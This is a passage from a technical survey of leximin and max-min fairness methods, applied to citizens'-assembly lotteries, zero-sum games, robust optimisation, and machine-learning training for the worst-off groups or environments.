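2. Give each volunteer a weight, taken from the dual values of that problem. The weights add up to 1, and only volunteers with the lowest probability can have a positive weight.
3. Search all valid panels for the one whose members have the largest total weight. If this total exceeds the current lowest probability, add the panel to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

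The stopping rule guarantees an optimal lottery. Under any lottery, the lowest probability cannot exceed the weighted average of the volunteers' probabilities. That average equals the average total weight of the panels drawn, so it cannot exceed the largest total found in step 3. In the case with two seats, the final weights are ¼ for each of the four people in the first group. Every valid panel contains exactly one of them, so its total weight is ¼, and no lottery can give everyone a probability above ¼.

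LEXIMIN runs this procedure repeatedly. After each round, it fixes the probabilities of the volunteers with positive weights, using the same property of dual values that Danna and colleagues used for network flows. If the first round returns (¾, ¼) for the second group, the person with ¼ has a weight of zero, so LEXIMIN does not fix that probability, and the next round raises it to ½.

The organiser can also randomise between lotteries, which makes the set of achievable probability vectors convex. The leximin optimum is therefore unique and max-min fair, as it is on a network with divisible capacity.

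### Results from ten assemblies

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the method the UK's Sortition Foundation had previously used. LEGACY fills one seat at a time. For each feature, it divides the number of seats still needed to reach the lower quota by the number of remaining volunteers with that feature. It then picks a random volunteer who has the feature with the highest ratio, and starts again if it cannot complete a valid panel.

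The LEGACY algorithm can give a volunteer almost no chance of selection even when the quotas don't require it. Suppose a 200-person panel needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives, and the pool contains 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Drawing 100 men and 100 women at random would meet the quotas and give everyone a 10% chance. But liberals are slightly scarcer than women, and men slightly scarcer than conservatives, so LEGACY alternates between picking liberals and picking men. The conservative woman is neither, so she is passed over for the first 198 seats and her chance of selection is at most 0.2%.

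The study used data from ten real assemblies run by six organisations in Europe and North America. These are four of them:

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average probability | Lowest under LEGACY (at most) | Lowest under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Sortition Foundation | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
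| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |

Across the ten assemblies, the lowest selection probability under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the average. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower probability under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN also reduced the Gini coefficient by 5 to 16 percentage points in nine of the assemblies and barely changed it in the MASS LBP assembly. Running LEXIMIN on a laptop took between one second and 67 minutes.

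Flanigan and colleagues calculate that people whom LEGACY rarely picked would typically have had to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person to make up for it. This is impossible when 2% to 5% of people already accept invitations.

MAXIMIN would have raised the lowest probability just as far as leximin did, so the comparison with LEGACY doesn't isolate the benefit of leximin's later passes. The comparison is strong evidence for optimising the probabilities, but weaker evidence for continuing to optimise once the lowest one has been maximised.

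By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels, and organisations in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had adopted it too. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, some of them repeated, and drew a three-digit number live. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting the panels that included them.

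### Misreporting and the GOLDILOCKS reply

Volunteers describe their own features, and a false answer can improve their chances of selection. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledged that this is partly unavoidable, because any method that enforces quotas must favour under-represented groups. Baharav and Flanigan argue in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) that LEXIMIN makes the problem much worse because it raises low selection probabilities without regard for high ones. They report that a volunteer can sometimes guarantee a seat under LEXIMIN by lying.

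An example based on one of theirs shows how. Suppose an assembly on transport has 20 seats, and the quotas require 10 renters, 10 homeowners, 10 drivers and 10 non-drivers. The pool consists of 1,000 renters who don't drive and 1,000 homeowners who do, so everyone can have a 1% chance of being selected. Then 50 people from each group lie about themselves. Of these 100 people, 99 claim to be renters who drive, and one claims to be a homeowner who doesn't.

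To meet the quotas, a panel must contain equal numbers of driving renters and non-driving homeowners. Each of the 99 can therefore serve only alongside the one supposed non-driving homeowner, so their selection probabilities add up to that person's. To give the 99 the same probability as the honest volunteers, LEXIMIN must give that remaining liar a 94% chance of selection.

The first pass alone produces this result, because every lottery with the highest possible minimum gives that person 94%. MAXIMIN is therefore just as vulnerable, and the example is not a reason to stop after one pass. In data from nine real assemblies, Baharav and Flanigan found that MAXIMIN and LEXIMIN had the same highest probability in eight. In the ninth, MAXIMIN's highest probability was 50% above the lowest achievable value and LEXIMIN's was 11% above it, so the later passes helped in that case.

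The opposite approach is to make the highest probability as low as possible. This removes most of the incentive to lie, but it neglects people at the bottom. In eight of the nine assemblies, it left someone with a probability of zero or close to it. Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, GOLDILOCKS, minimises

(highest probability)/(k/n) + γ × (k/n)/(lowest probability),

where γ sets the importance of the lowest probability. They mostly use γ = 1. In the transport example, the three methods give these probabilities:

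| Method | Supposed non-driving homeowner | Each of the 99 supposed driving renters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 94% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| GOLDILOCKS (γ = 1) | 10% | 0.10% | 1.04% |
| Lowest possible maximum | 1.05% | 0.01% | 1.05% |

Baharav and Flanigan prove a general version of this difference. If c people in a pool of n may lie, and many people share each combination of features in the honest pool, GOLDILOCKS limits any liar's gain to the order of √c/n. Under LEXIMIN, the gain can be on the order of c/n. If a fixed share of the pool lies, recruiting more volunteers therefore makes GOLDILOCKS more resistant to manipulation but may not help LEXIMIN. These worst-case results assume that the liars know the algorithm and everyone else's features.

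Protecting against lying can reduce honest people's chances of selection, because no algorithm can tell from the answers alone who is honest. If the 99 driving renters were real, GOLDILOCKS would cut their chances from 0.95% to 0.10% even though they had not lied. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common lying is, and organisers could also reduce lying by checking some answers.

The conflict was usually milder in the nine real assemblies. In seven of them, GOLDILOCKS's minimum and maximum probabilities were both within 10% of the best possible. In the hardest case, its minimum was 70% of the best possible and its maximum was 38% above the best possible, while LEXIMIN's maximum was 3.5 times the best possible. LEXIMIN achieved the best possible maximum in four assemblies.

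If the quotas can be met only by including one particular volunteer, that person's probability of selection is 1 under every method. The first term of the GOLDILOCKS formula is then fixed, so it does nothing to limit the second-highest probability. This is the usual weakness of a bottleneck objective, here affecting the highest probabilities rather than the lowest. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) observed that GOLDILOCKS tends to give several volunteers high probabilities in such cases. They tested a smoothed version, which organisers have used. It has a unique optimum and takes all the high probabilities into account, although the largest still have the most influence.

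### Choosing the most random lottery

Even LEXIMIN leaves a choice open, because different lotteries can give each volunteer the same probability of selection. In the case with two seats, the organiser could make all eight valid panels equally likely, or use only four, pairing two members of the first group with one member of the second and the remaining two with the second group's other member. Everyone's probability is the same in both lotteries, but the second excludes some pairs that the first allows. Column generation tends to produce such restricted lotteries because it uses few panels.

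De Azevedo and Gölz propose choosing the lottery with the highest *entropy*, a standard measure of randomness. Their algorithm MAXENTROPY makes every valid panel equally likely. This gives the same probabilities as drawing k volunteers at random and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas, but the algorithm avoids most of the failed draws by counting possible panels. A second algorithm, FAIRMAXENTROPY, starts from a set of target probabilities, such as LEXIMIN's, and looks for the most random lottery that matches them.

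MAXENTROPY also discourages lying. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, its resistance to manipulation is asymptotically optimal. In the transport example, the supposed non-driving homeowner has only a 1.1% chance of selection. However, each of the 99 supposed driving renters has a chance of about 0.01%, so honest driving renters would have almost no chance of serving. In the example with five volunteers, MAXENTROPY gives Ella a chance of 2/5, although everyone could have at least ½.

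De Azevedo and Gölz assembled data from 86 real selection problems. For the 47 on which they could compare these four methods, the results were:

| Method | Lowest probability (mean) | Lowest probability (median) | Highest probability (mean) | Gini coefficient (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 2.1% | 0.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 |
| MAXENTROPY | 3.4% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 0.478 |
| GOLDILOCKS | 7.7% | 5.0% | 95.8% | 0.443 |
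| LEXIMIN | 8.0% | 5.2% | 97.5% | 0.441 |

GOLDILOCKS kept the lowest selection probability close to LEXIMIN's but barely reduced the highest. The median highest probability was 100% under all four methods, so in many assemblies the quotas may have left little room to lower it. MAXENTROPY was fairer than LEGACY but gave the least likely volunteers a much lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN did.

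MAXENTROPY's advantage was that it produced more varied panels. Its normalised score for the number of different combinations of features on a panel averaged 0.914 over 39 assemblies, compared with 0.823 for LEXIMIN with column generation. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often the selected panels still met those quotas. For many categories, the column-generation lotteries had no chance of meeting the removed quotas, because none of the few panels they used did so.

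FAIRMAXENTROPY scored 0.910 for diversity when given LEXIMIN's probabilities as targets, which suggests that column generation, not leximin itself, causes most of the loss of diversity. But the algorithm starts from MAXENTROPY's lottery and moves towards the targets in steps. On one of the assemblies that de Azevedo and Gölz show in detail, it completed only two steps within the 30-minute limit and was still clearly short of the targets. Some of its diversity may therefore come from not having reached LEXIMIN's probabilities.

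Computing time also limits both algorithms. MAXENTROPY found a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of the 86 problems, and FAIRMAXENTROPY, using LEXIMIN's targets, produced results for 48. De Azevedo and Gölz have published their code and plan to offer MAXENTROPY on Panelot, a free website where organisers can already run LEXIMIN.

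## Playing against an opponent and planning for the worst scenario

So far, each entry of an outcome vector has belonged to a different person, flow or coalition. The entries can also be a single decision-maker's payoffs in different circumstances, only one of which will occur. The reason to look beyond the worst entry is then prudence rather than fairness.

The simplest case is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a player chooses between row A, which always gives a payoff of 0, and row B, which gives 0 if the opponent moves left and 5 if the opponent moves right. Both rows guarantee 0, so both are maximin strategies. A competent opponent always moves left, so the choice of row makes no difference. But if the opponent mistakenly moves right, the player gets 5 more by having chosen B.

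B dominates A, yet A can be part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of maximin strategies, so a solver that looks for an equilibrium may return either row. *Mistakes in Games* (2019) defines a mistake as a strategy that has probability zero in every equilibrium. Moving right is such a mistake, and a player who chooses A gains nothing from it.

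### Dresher's procedure for exploiting mistakes

Rejecting dominated strategies does not always determine how a player should respond to an opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, describe parsimonious penny matching, a game in which Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, or only pretends to hide one. Alice guesses heads or tails and wins the penny if she is right. If she guesses heads with probability p, her expected winnings against Bob's three moves are (p, 1 − p, 0).

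Bob should only pretend to hide a penny, so Alice can guarantee only 0, whatever p she chooses. None of the resulting vectors dominates another, because each adds up to 1. But if Bob does hide a penny, Alice may win nothing if she always guesses heads, whereas guessing heads half the time wins her half a penny on average, whichever way up the penny is.

The procedure that Melvin Dresher published in 1961 selects the even mix:

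1. Find the highest payoff that the player can guarantee, and all the strategies that guarantee it.
2. Find the opponent's moves against which at least one of these strategies earns more than the guarantee. These moves are the mistakes.
3. Assume that the opponent makes one of these mistakes. Among the strategies from step 1, find those that guarantee the most against them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining strategies and mistakes until no remaining move can yield more than the latest guarantee.

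In the penny game, the first pass guarantees Alice 0 whatever p is, so it keeps every p. Hiding the penny is a mistake for her opponent, whether it is heads up or tails up, so the second pass maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p, which gives p = ½. Alice's payoffs are then (½, ½, 0).

This is the max-min programming used for networks, with the opponent's moves in place of flows. The saturated entries are the moves that no remaining strategy can exploit. Because the player can mix strategies in any proportions, the set of expected payoff vectors is convex and compact, so the procedure ends at a single vector that is both the leximin optimum and max-min fair.

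Dresher's original version lists every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Miltersen and Sørensen describe the set with linear constraints instead. Each pass then solves one linear program to find the new guarantee and another to find all the exploitable moves. If the opponent has n moves, the method solves at most n programs of each kind.

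The second program lets the weights on the player's strategies add up to any total, so even a small gain above the guarantee can be scaled up to 1. It then caps each move's gain at 1 and maximises the sum. In the solution, every exploitable move scores 1 and every other move scores 0. This finds all the saturated entries at once, which the test based on dual values may not do.

A strategy that earns more from one of the opponent's mistakes can earn less from another. In *Protective Behavior in Games*, Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996) give a game whose payoff rows, with 5 added to every entry, are (4, 3, 4) and (0, 3, 5). The most the player can guarantee is 3, which requires choosing the first row at least three-quarters of the time. Choosing it exactly three-quarters of the time gives expected payoffs of (3, 3, 4.25). Dresher's procedure selects the first row alone, which gives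 (4, 3, 4). That earns 1 more if the opponent plays the first column but 0.25 less if the opponent plays the third. Neither strategy dominates the other, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

### What the procedure assumes about the opponent

Game theorists have also tried to rule out unreasonable equilibria by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes. In Roger Myerson's version, each player makes every move with some positive probability, but a worse move is at most ε times as likely as a better one. A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of such behaviour as ε approaches zero.

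If Alice always guessed heads, Bob would lose nothing by hiding the penny tails up, but he would lose a penny by hiding it heads up. Nearly all his slips would then be tails, so Alice should guess tails instead. Always guessing tails fails for the same reason, and in the only proper equilibrium Alice guesses heads and tails with equal probability.

Eric van Damme proved that if both players use Dresher's procedure, the result is a proper equilibrium. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games the proper equilibria are exactly the pairs of *protective* strategies, which raise the worst payoff and then the next worst. *The Nucleolus of a Matrix Game and Other Nucleoli* shows that these strategies also form the nucleolus of the game, a counterpart of the nucleolus used to divide a coalition's earnings.

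The two approaches agree because the mistakes that hurt the opponent least also help the player least. A proper equilibrium assumes that these mistakes are by far the most likely, which gives the player a reason to raise the lowest payoffs first. However, real opponents may err in other ways. If Alice has noticed that Bob favours heads when he hides a penny, always guessing heads earns her more than mixing evenly and still guarantees her at least 0.

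The link also depends on the players having opposite interests. In a game from Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues where the players' interests are not opposite, player 2 has two plausible mistakes. The protective strategy gives player 1 a payoff of ⅔ against either one. In the proper equilibrium, both mistakes reduce player 2's payoff by the same amount, and player 1 gets a payoff of 1 against one mistake and ½ against the other.

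Players have debated whether to abandon equilibrium play against a weak opponent since Daniel Ellsberg's 1956 essay on the "reluctant duelist". Dresher's procedure never abandons it, because it chooses only between strategies that keep the full guarantee. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) gives two conditions under which a player may change the probabilities of moves that the equilibrium uses, but may never use other moves. That result applies to *generic* zero-sum games, meaning those without special coincidences among the payoffs. These games have only one equilibrium, so the maximin strategy is unique and the later passes of Dresher's procedure have nothing to choose between.

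Games with many stages are often not generic in this sense, because a strategy must specify what to do after moves that a competent opponent never makes. Miltersen and Sørensen report that Alex Selby met this problem when computing a strategy for a form of Texas hold'em poker. They illustrate it with a game in which Bob hides a penny and may then give Alice an extra penny before she guesses heads or tails. The gift is a mistake, so Alice's reply to it does not affect her guarantee of half a penny on average. Their earlier algorithm returned a strategy that always guesses heads after a gift, which guarantees her only 1 penny in that case, while guessing heads or tails with equal probability would guarantee 1.5 on average.

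### Robust plans that waste good scenarios

Weather and markets do not try to harm anyone, but planners who cannot predict them often prepare for the worst case anyway. *Robust optimisation* begins with an *uncertainty set*, which contains all the scenarios that the planner wants to guard against. A plan is *robustly optimal* if its worst payoff over this set is as high as possible. In the linear version, the planner chooses a vector x to maximise the smallest value of

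u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ

over all scenarios u in the uncertainty set U. For an investor, x could be the amounts invested in each asset and u the returns.

Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, point out that a robustly optimal plan may do worse than necessary when the worst case does not occur. They call a plan *Pareto robustly optimal* if it is robustly optimal and no other feasible plan does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one.

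For linear problems, checking a single scenario is enough, even when U is infinite, as long as that scenario lies inside U and not on its edge. For example, if U consists of a few basic scenarios and all their mixtures, any mixture that gives every basic scenario some weight works.

To see why, suppose a plan y dominates x. The advantage of y over x is a linear function of the scenario that is never negative on U and is positive somewhere. If it were zero at an inside scenario, it would rise towards a scenario where it is positive and become negative in the opposite direction, which is impossible. So y is also strictly better at the inside scenario. Therefore, no plan dominates one that is best there among all robustly optimal plans.

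*Introduction to Robust Optimization* (Iancu, 2024) also gives a test of whether an existing plan is Pareto robustly optimal. The test searches for a feasible change that raises the payoff at the inside scenario as much as possible without lowering it in any scenario. If the largest gain is zero, the plan is already Pareto robustly optimal. If the gain is positive, making the change produces a plan that is. The test takes about as much computation as solving the original robust problem.

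The two ways of using the inside scenario can give different plans. The test produces a plan that is at least as good as the original in every scenario, but optimising over all robustly optimal plans may select one that is worse in some scenarios.

Iancu gives an example with four scenarios and their mixtures. A plan's payoffs x₁ to x₄ must be non-negative and satisfy

x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 6, x₃ + x₄ ≤ 5, x₂ + x₄ ≤ 5.

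The highest possible minimum is 1. The plans (1, 2, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 2, 1) are both Pareto robustly optimal, but their average, (1, 3, 3, 1), is not, because (1, 3, 3, 2) dominates it. A committee that compromises by averaging two efficient plans can therefore choose an inefficient one.

The choice of solver also matters. If any robustly optimal plan is dominated, so is every plan in the interior of the set of robustly optimal plans, because each can be moved slightly in the same improving direction. Interior-point solvers tend to return these interior plans. The simplex method returns a corner of the set, which may or may not be dominated, so Iancu considers it the better choice for robust problems.

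Iancu and Trichakis tested their method on three kinds of problem, using 10,000 instances in their experiments:

- *Portfolios.* An investor divides money among assets whose returns can deviate from their expected values, with deviations that balance out overall.
- *Inventory.* A warehouse supplies several retailers with different costs and profit margins, and shared market factors drive demand.
- *Projects.* A manager spends a limited budget on speeding up tasks in order to finish as early as possible in the worst case. Each task can be delayed, but the total delay is limited.

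They measured the gain in the expected scenario and the largest gain in any scenario, and concluded that their plans had "a significant potential upside" over ordinary robust plans. The largest gain may occur in a very unlikely scenario, so the gain in the expected scenario better indicates what a planner would usually gain.

### Decisions in two stages

Many plans leave some decisions until the planner knows more. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (ten Eikelder, Ajdari and colleagues, 2021) found several treatment plans that were equally good in the worst case but differed in other scenarios. To choose between them, it extended Pareto robust optimality to two-stage problems.

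Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, develop the general theory for linear problems and illustrate it with a simplified two-stage tumour treatment. Two parts of the tumour each need a dose somewhere between 50 and 60, but doctors learn the exact requirements only after the first stage. Both parts receive the same dose, and each stage must deliver between 20 and 40. The aim is to keep the total dose low, because healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of it.

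The worst case requires 60 in total, and any first dose from 20 to 40 allows this. But a first dose of 35 makes the total at least 55, even if the tumour turns out to need only 50. The totals under three plans are:

| Doses needed | First dose 25, then adjust | First dose 35, then adjust | First dose 35, then always 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

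If the planner treats the second dose as fixed in advance, the last plan passes the single-stage test, because every robustly optimal plan with a fixed second dose delivers 60 in all scenarios. If the second dose can vary, the first plan dominates the other two. The first dose matters most in practice, since doctors can recalculate the second once they have the measurements but cannot take back radiation already delivered.

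Bertsimas and colleagues prove that an undominated first-stage decision exists if the set of feasible first-stage decisions is compact. If the set is unbounded, there may be no such decision. Suppose a planner can choose any x ≥ 0 and receives xz, where z lies between 0 and 1. Every x yields 0 in the worst case, z = 0, but a larger x yields more in every other scenario, so every choice is dominated.

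Their algorithm starts with a robustly optimal first-stage decision. It then searches for an alternative that does better in some new scenario while keeping its cost within set limits in the scenarios examined so far. If the alternative is also optimal in the worst case over the whole uncertainty set, it replaces the current decision. Otherwise, the algorithm adds a scenario that rules out the alternative and searches again. These search problems are hard to solve exactly, so Bertsimas and colleagues used a method that may stop at a local optimum.

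The algorithm was tested on 250 problems of choosing which of 40 possible facilities to open before knowing the demand from 20 customers. Each customer's demand could vary between 8 and 12, with total demand capped at 200. Finding an initial plan for the worst case took 251 seconds on average, and looking for a better one took another 78.

The algorithm changed which facilities to open in 31% of the problems. In those problems, the median change affected four facilities, counting both openings and closures. The cost savings relative to the initial plan were:

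| Demand | Smallest saving | Median saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario with the largest difference | 0.21% | 1.52% | 4.51% |
| Expected demand | −1.14% | 0.54% | 2.15% |
| Average of 10 random scenarios | −0.78% | 0.57% | 2.03% |

The negative savings contradict the claim by Bertsimas and colleagues that plans of this kind bring only benefits. An undominated plan can still be worse than the plan it replaces in some scenarios, and their algorithm does not check for this. A planner who wants an improvement without any losses has to require that the new plan be at least as good in every scenario, as the single-stage test does.

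The paper also compares its plans with single-stage Pareto robust plans in which shipments follow a fixed linear formula. In the scenario with the largest difference, the median saving was 11.5%. It fell to 1.84% when the single-stage plans could also recalculate their shipments after demand became known. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from more flexible shipping rather than better locations.

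The extra search may help less often than even the modest savings suggest. Bertsimas and colleagues found that ties between first-stage decisions were especially common when the data were whole numbers, as their test data were. Real costs with many decimal places would probably produce fewer ties.

### Choosing between undominated plans

A planner can reject a dominated plan without knowing how likely each scenario is. If B does at least as well as A in every scenario, B's expected payoff is at least as high whatever the probabilities are. Against an opponent who never makes mistakes, B loses its advantage but still does no worse than A. The planner could still prefer A for a reason outside the model, such as a simpler contract, but should then add that reason to the payoffs and compare the plans again.

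Once only undominated plans remain, dominance gives no further guidance. In the problem with four scenarios, all the plans below guarantee 1, and none dominates another:

| Rule | Plan selected |
|---|---|
| Inside scenario with 25% weight on each basic scenario | (1, 3, 3, 2) |
| Inside scenario with 70% weight on the fourth and 10% on each of the others | (1, 1, 1, 4) |
| Leximin | (1, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |

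The position of the inside scenario acts like a set of probabilities, because Iancu and Trichakis's method is the tie-break by largest sum from the first section with a weight on each scenario. Any inside scenario removes dominated plans, but a planner who wants the choice among the remaining plans to reflect what is likely has to choose the inside scenario accordingly. *Reducing Conservatism in Pareto Robust Optimization* notes the related limitation that another plan may do better throughout a chosen part of the uncertainty set, even when none does better throughout the whole set.

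In decision theory, a person chooses under *ignorance* when they know which states of the world are possible but have no basis for giving them probabilities. Maximin and leximin both apply to such choices because neither uses probabilities, but only leximin rules out every dominated option. Neither rule requires comparing one person's gains with another's here, because all the payoffs belong to the same decision-maker.

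Leximin can depend on how finely someone describes the states, which is a serious objection to it. Suppose option X pays 0 if it rains and 3 if it is dry, while option Y pays 2 if it rains and 0 if it is dry. Both have a worst payoff of 0, so leximin compares the 3 with the 2 and selects X. If we divide rain into light rain and heavy rain without changing any payoff, X pays (0, 0, 3) and Y pays (2, 2, 0), so leximin now selects Y.

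Giving every state equal weight has the same flaw, because X has the larger total before the division and Y has the larger total afterwards. The protective criterion that Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues study avoids this flaw by comparing which states produce the worst payoff, not how many do. Since X and Y do worst in different states, the criterion does not rank them under either description. This makes it consistent, but it may leave the decision-maker without an answer.

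The problem disappears if the decision-maker can divide an investment between the options. Putting two-fifths into X and three-fifths into Y yields 1.2 in every state, and leximin selects this mix however many kinds of rain there are. This is an instance of a result by Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues, who prove that the protective criterion and a version that counts states select the same strategies when players can mix. But if the decision-maker can mix only by tossing a weighted coin, 1.2 is just the average payoff, and the actual payoff may still be 0.

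Mixing raises a different objection. Someone maximising the expected payoff would be willing to choose this mix only if the probability of dry weather was 40%. If X's payoff in dry weather doubled to 6, leximin would put only a quarter into X. The same person would be willing to choose that mix only if the probability was 25%, even though higher profits in dry weather do not make dry weather less likely.

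The same adjustment makes sense against an opponent, who has more reason to avoid mistakes that do them more harm. So the argument from proper equilibrium supports leximin in zero-sum games but does not apply to weather or markets. A defender of leximin can reply that the mix is a hedge, not a belief about the weather. That is a good reason for someone who needs a secure income, but a weaker one for someone who can get through a bad year.

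Leximin also gives priority to lower payoffs above the worst one. It ranks (0, 1, 1) above (0, 0.9, 1000), although both have the same worst payoff. If the payoffs belonged to three people, the second could object to losing 0.1 for the third's benefit. Here they all belong to one decision-maker, who would be giving up 0.1 in one state to gain 999 in another. Wanting to be safe in the worst case is not enough to justify refusing that exchange.

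Planners who use worst-case methods also often know something about the probabilities, and use them to choose the uncertainty set. Iancu describes an investor who can hold cash with a guaranteed 5% return or buy 199 risky assets with independent returns, known averages and known ranges. If the uncertainty set includes every combination of returns within those ranges, the only robustly optimal plan is to hold cash, since each risky asset can return less than 5%. Because no other plan is robustly optimal, this one is also Pareto robustly optimal, and leximin cannot improve on it. Excluding very unlikely combinations from the set raises the best worst-case return to 12%, with at most a 0.5% chance that the actual return is lower.

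## Training machine-learning models for the worst-off group or environment

A machine-learning model usually has to work for many groups of people, or in many environments, with a single set of parameters. Training adjusts those parameters to improve the model's results on data. The outcome vector lists the results for each group or environment, and improving one entry can worsen another.

### Minimising the largest group error

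A model's *risk* for a group is its average loss on that group, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the true value, for example by the squared difference between them. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO (2019), trains a model to minimise the largest group risk.

Suppose a hospital predicts recovery times by adding a times one test result to b times another. Patients in group A have taken only the first test, so the formula uses 0 for their second result. The two groups' risks are

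A: 4 + (a − 1)², B: 1 + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)².

The 4 and the 1 are *irreducible* errors, caused by chance differences that no such formula can predict. The larger risk cannot fall below 4, and it equals 4 whenever a = 1 and b is between about −0.73 and 2.73. With b = 1 the risks are (4, 1), which dominate the risks of (4, 2) when b = 0 and the hospital ignores the second test. Once B's risk is below 4, improving b does not lower the objective.

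In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) show that such waste is impossible if every group's risk is *strictly convex*, meaning that averaging the parameters of two different models always gives a risk below the average of their risks. If one model dominates another, averaging their parameters gives a model with a lower risk than the dominated one for every group, so the dominated model cannot minimise the largest risk. Strict convexity also means that only one model is optimal, so later passes would have no other models to choose from.

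This result does not apply to the hospital example, even though the loss is squared, because A's risk does not depend on b. Han and colleagues note that strict convexity can also fail when a model has more parameters than the data can determine, which is common in large neural networks.

Even without ties, a group with a large irreducible error can determine the model. Suppose both groups have taken only the first test, and the risks are 4 + (a − 0.5)² for A and 1 + (a − 2)² for B. Minimising the larger risk gives a = 0.5, which is ideal for A and leaves B with a risk of 3.25. This result is Pareto-optimal, and leximin selects it too. But B's patients could object that A's errors are mostly due to chance, and that a small increase in A's risk would lower B's risk by much more.

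### Measuring each group against its own best result

Han and colleagues address this objection by measuring how much of its possible improvement each group receives. A group's *relative improvement* under a model f is

(R(f₀) − R(f)) / (R(f₀) − R*),

where R is the group's risk, f₀ is a simple baseline, such as predicting the overall average for everyone, and R* is the lowest risk that any available model achieves for that group. Their method maximises the smallest relative improvement, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with groups as the players and the baseline as the disagreement point.

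The table applies three objectives to the last example, with a = 0 as the baseline. A group's *regret* here is its risk minus the lowest risk it could have.

| Objective | a | A's risk | B's risk | A's relative improvement | B's relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 4.25 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Minimise the largest risk | 0.5 | 4 | 3.25 | 100% | 44% |
| Minimise the largest regret | 1.25 | 4.56 | 1.56 | −125% | 86% |
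| Maximise the smallest relative improvement | 0.8 | 4.09 | 2.44 | 64% | 64% |

Minimising the largest regret leaves A worse off than the baseline does. Maximising the smallest relative improvement cannot leave any group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is among the available models, because the baseline scores 0 for every group, so the best smallest score is at least 0.

Survey data from North Dakota show the same pattern. When a model predicts income from age, the possible improvement is about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret gives a relative improvement of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers. The new method gives 57% for both groups.

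Han and colleagues examined 400 such cases, covering 50 states, four predictors, and workers divided by sex or by race. In 26% of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. The imbalance was often smaller when the model used all four predictors together. In California, for example, the ratio between men and women fell from about 1.9 with marital status alone to 1.22 with all four.

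As in bargaining, the method can produce a dominated result when there are three or more groups, so Han and colleagues add leximin, as Imai did. Their results require a convex, continuous loss and a convex, compact set of models. Under these conditions, averaging two models is at least as good for every group as choosing between them at random, so Imai's results for convex sets also apply.

The experiments do not test this refinement. All 400 cases have two groups, and with two groups the first pass already gives a Pareto-optimal result. The linear models also came from a Pareto frontier that Han and colleagues traced by trying 10,001 weightings of the two groups, so none of the methods could return a dominated model. Han and colleagues leave open how to compute the leximin solution efficiently for many groups.

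Relative improvement also depends on the baseline. In the example, changing the baseline from a = 0 to a = 0.4 would lower the selected a from 0.8 to about 0.59. If a group has little room for improvement, the method divides by a small number, which magnifies sampling error. Han and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from limited data that is inversely proportional to the room for improvement in the group that has the least.

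### Environments whose regret cannot fall

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. To prepare it for unfamiliar situations, developers train it on many *levels*, such as mazes with different layouts. In *unsupervised environment design*, an automated adversary selects the levels. An adversary that looked for the lowest reward would favour impossible levels, from which the agent can learn nothing. Many methods therefore look for the highest regret, which for a level θ is

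Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ).

Here π is the agent's *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, U is the expected reward, and π* is the best policy for that level. An impossible level has no regret, because even the best policy fails. A *minimax regret* policy minimises the largest regret over all levels.

This works well if one policy can be optimal on every level, but hidden information can make that impossible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at the left or right end, hidden from the agent. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The best it can do for both versions is to pick each end half the time, which earns 0 on average. A policy that always chose the correct end would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in both versions, and reducing it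 in one would increase it in the other.

Suppose the agent must also learn ordinary mazes, where it earns between 0 and 0.9, so its regret there cannot exceed 0.9. A policy with regrets of (1, 1, 0.9) in the two T-mazes and an ordinary maze is therefore just as good by the minimax criterion as one with (1, 1, 0). The adversary keeps selecting the T-mazes because their regret is highest, so the agent gets no practice at the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*.

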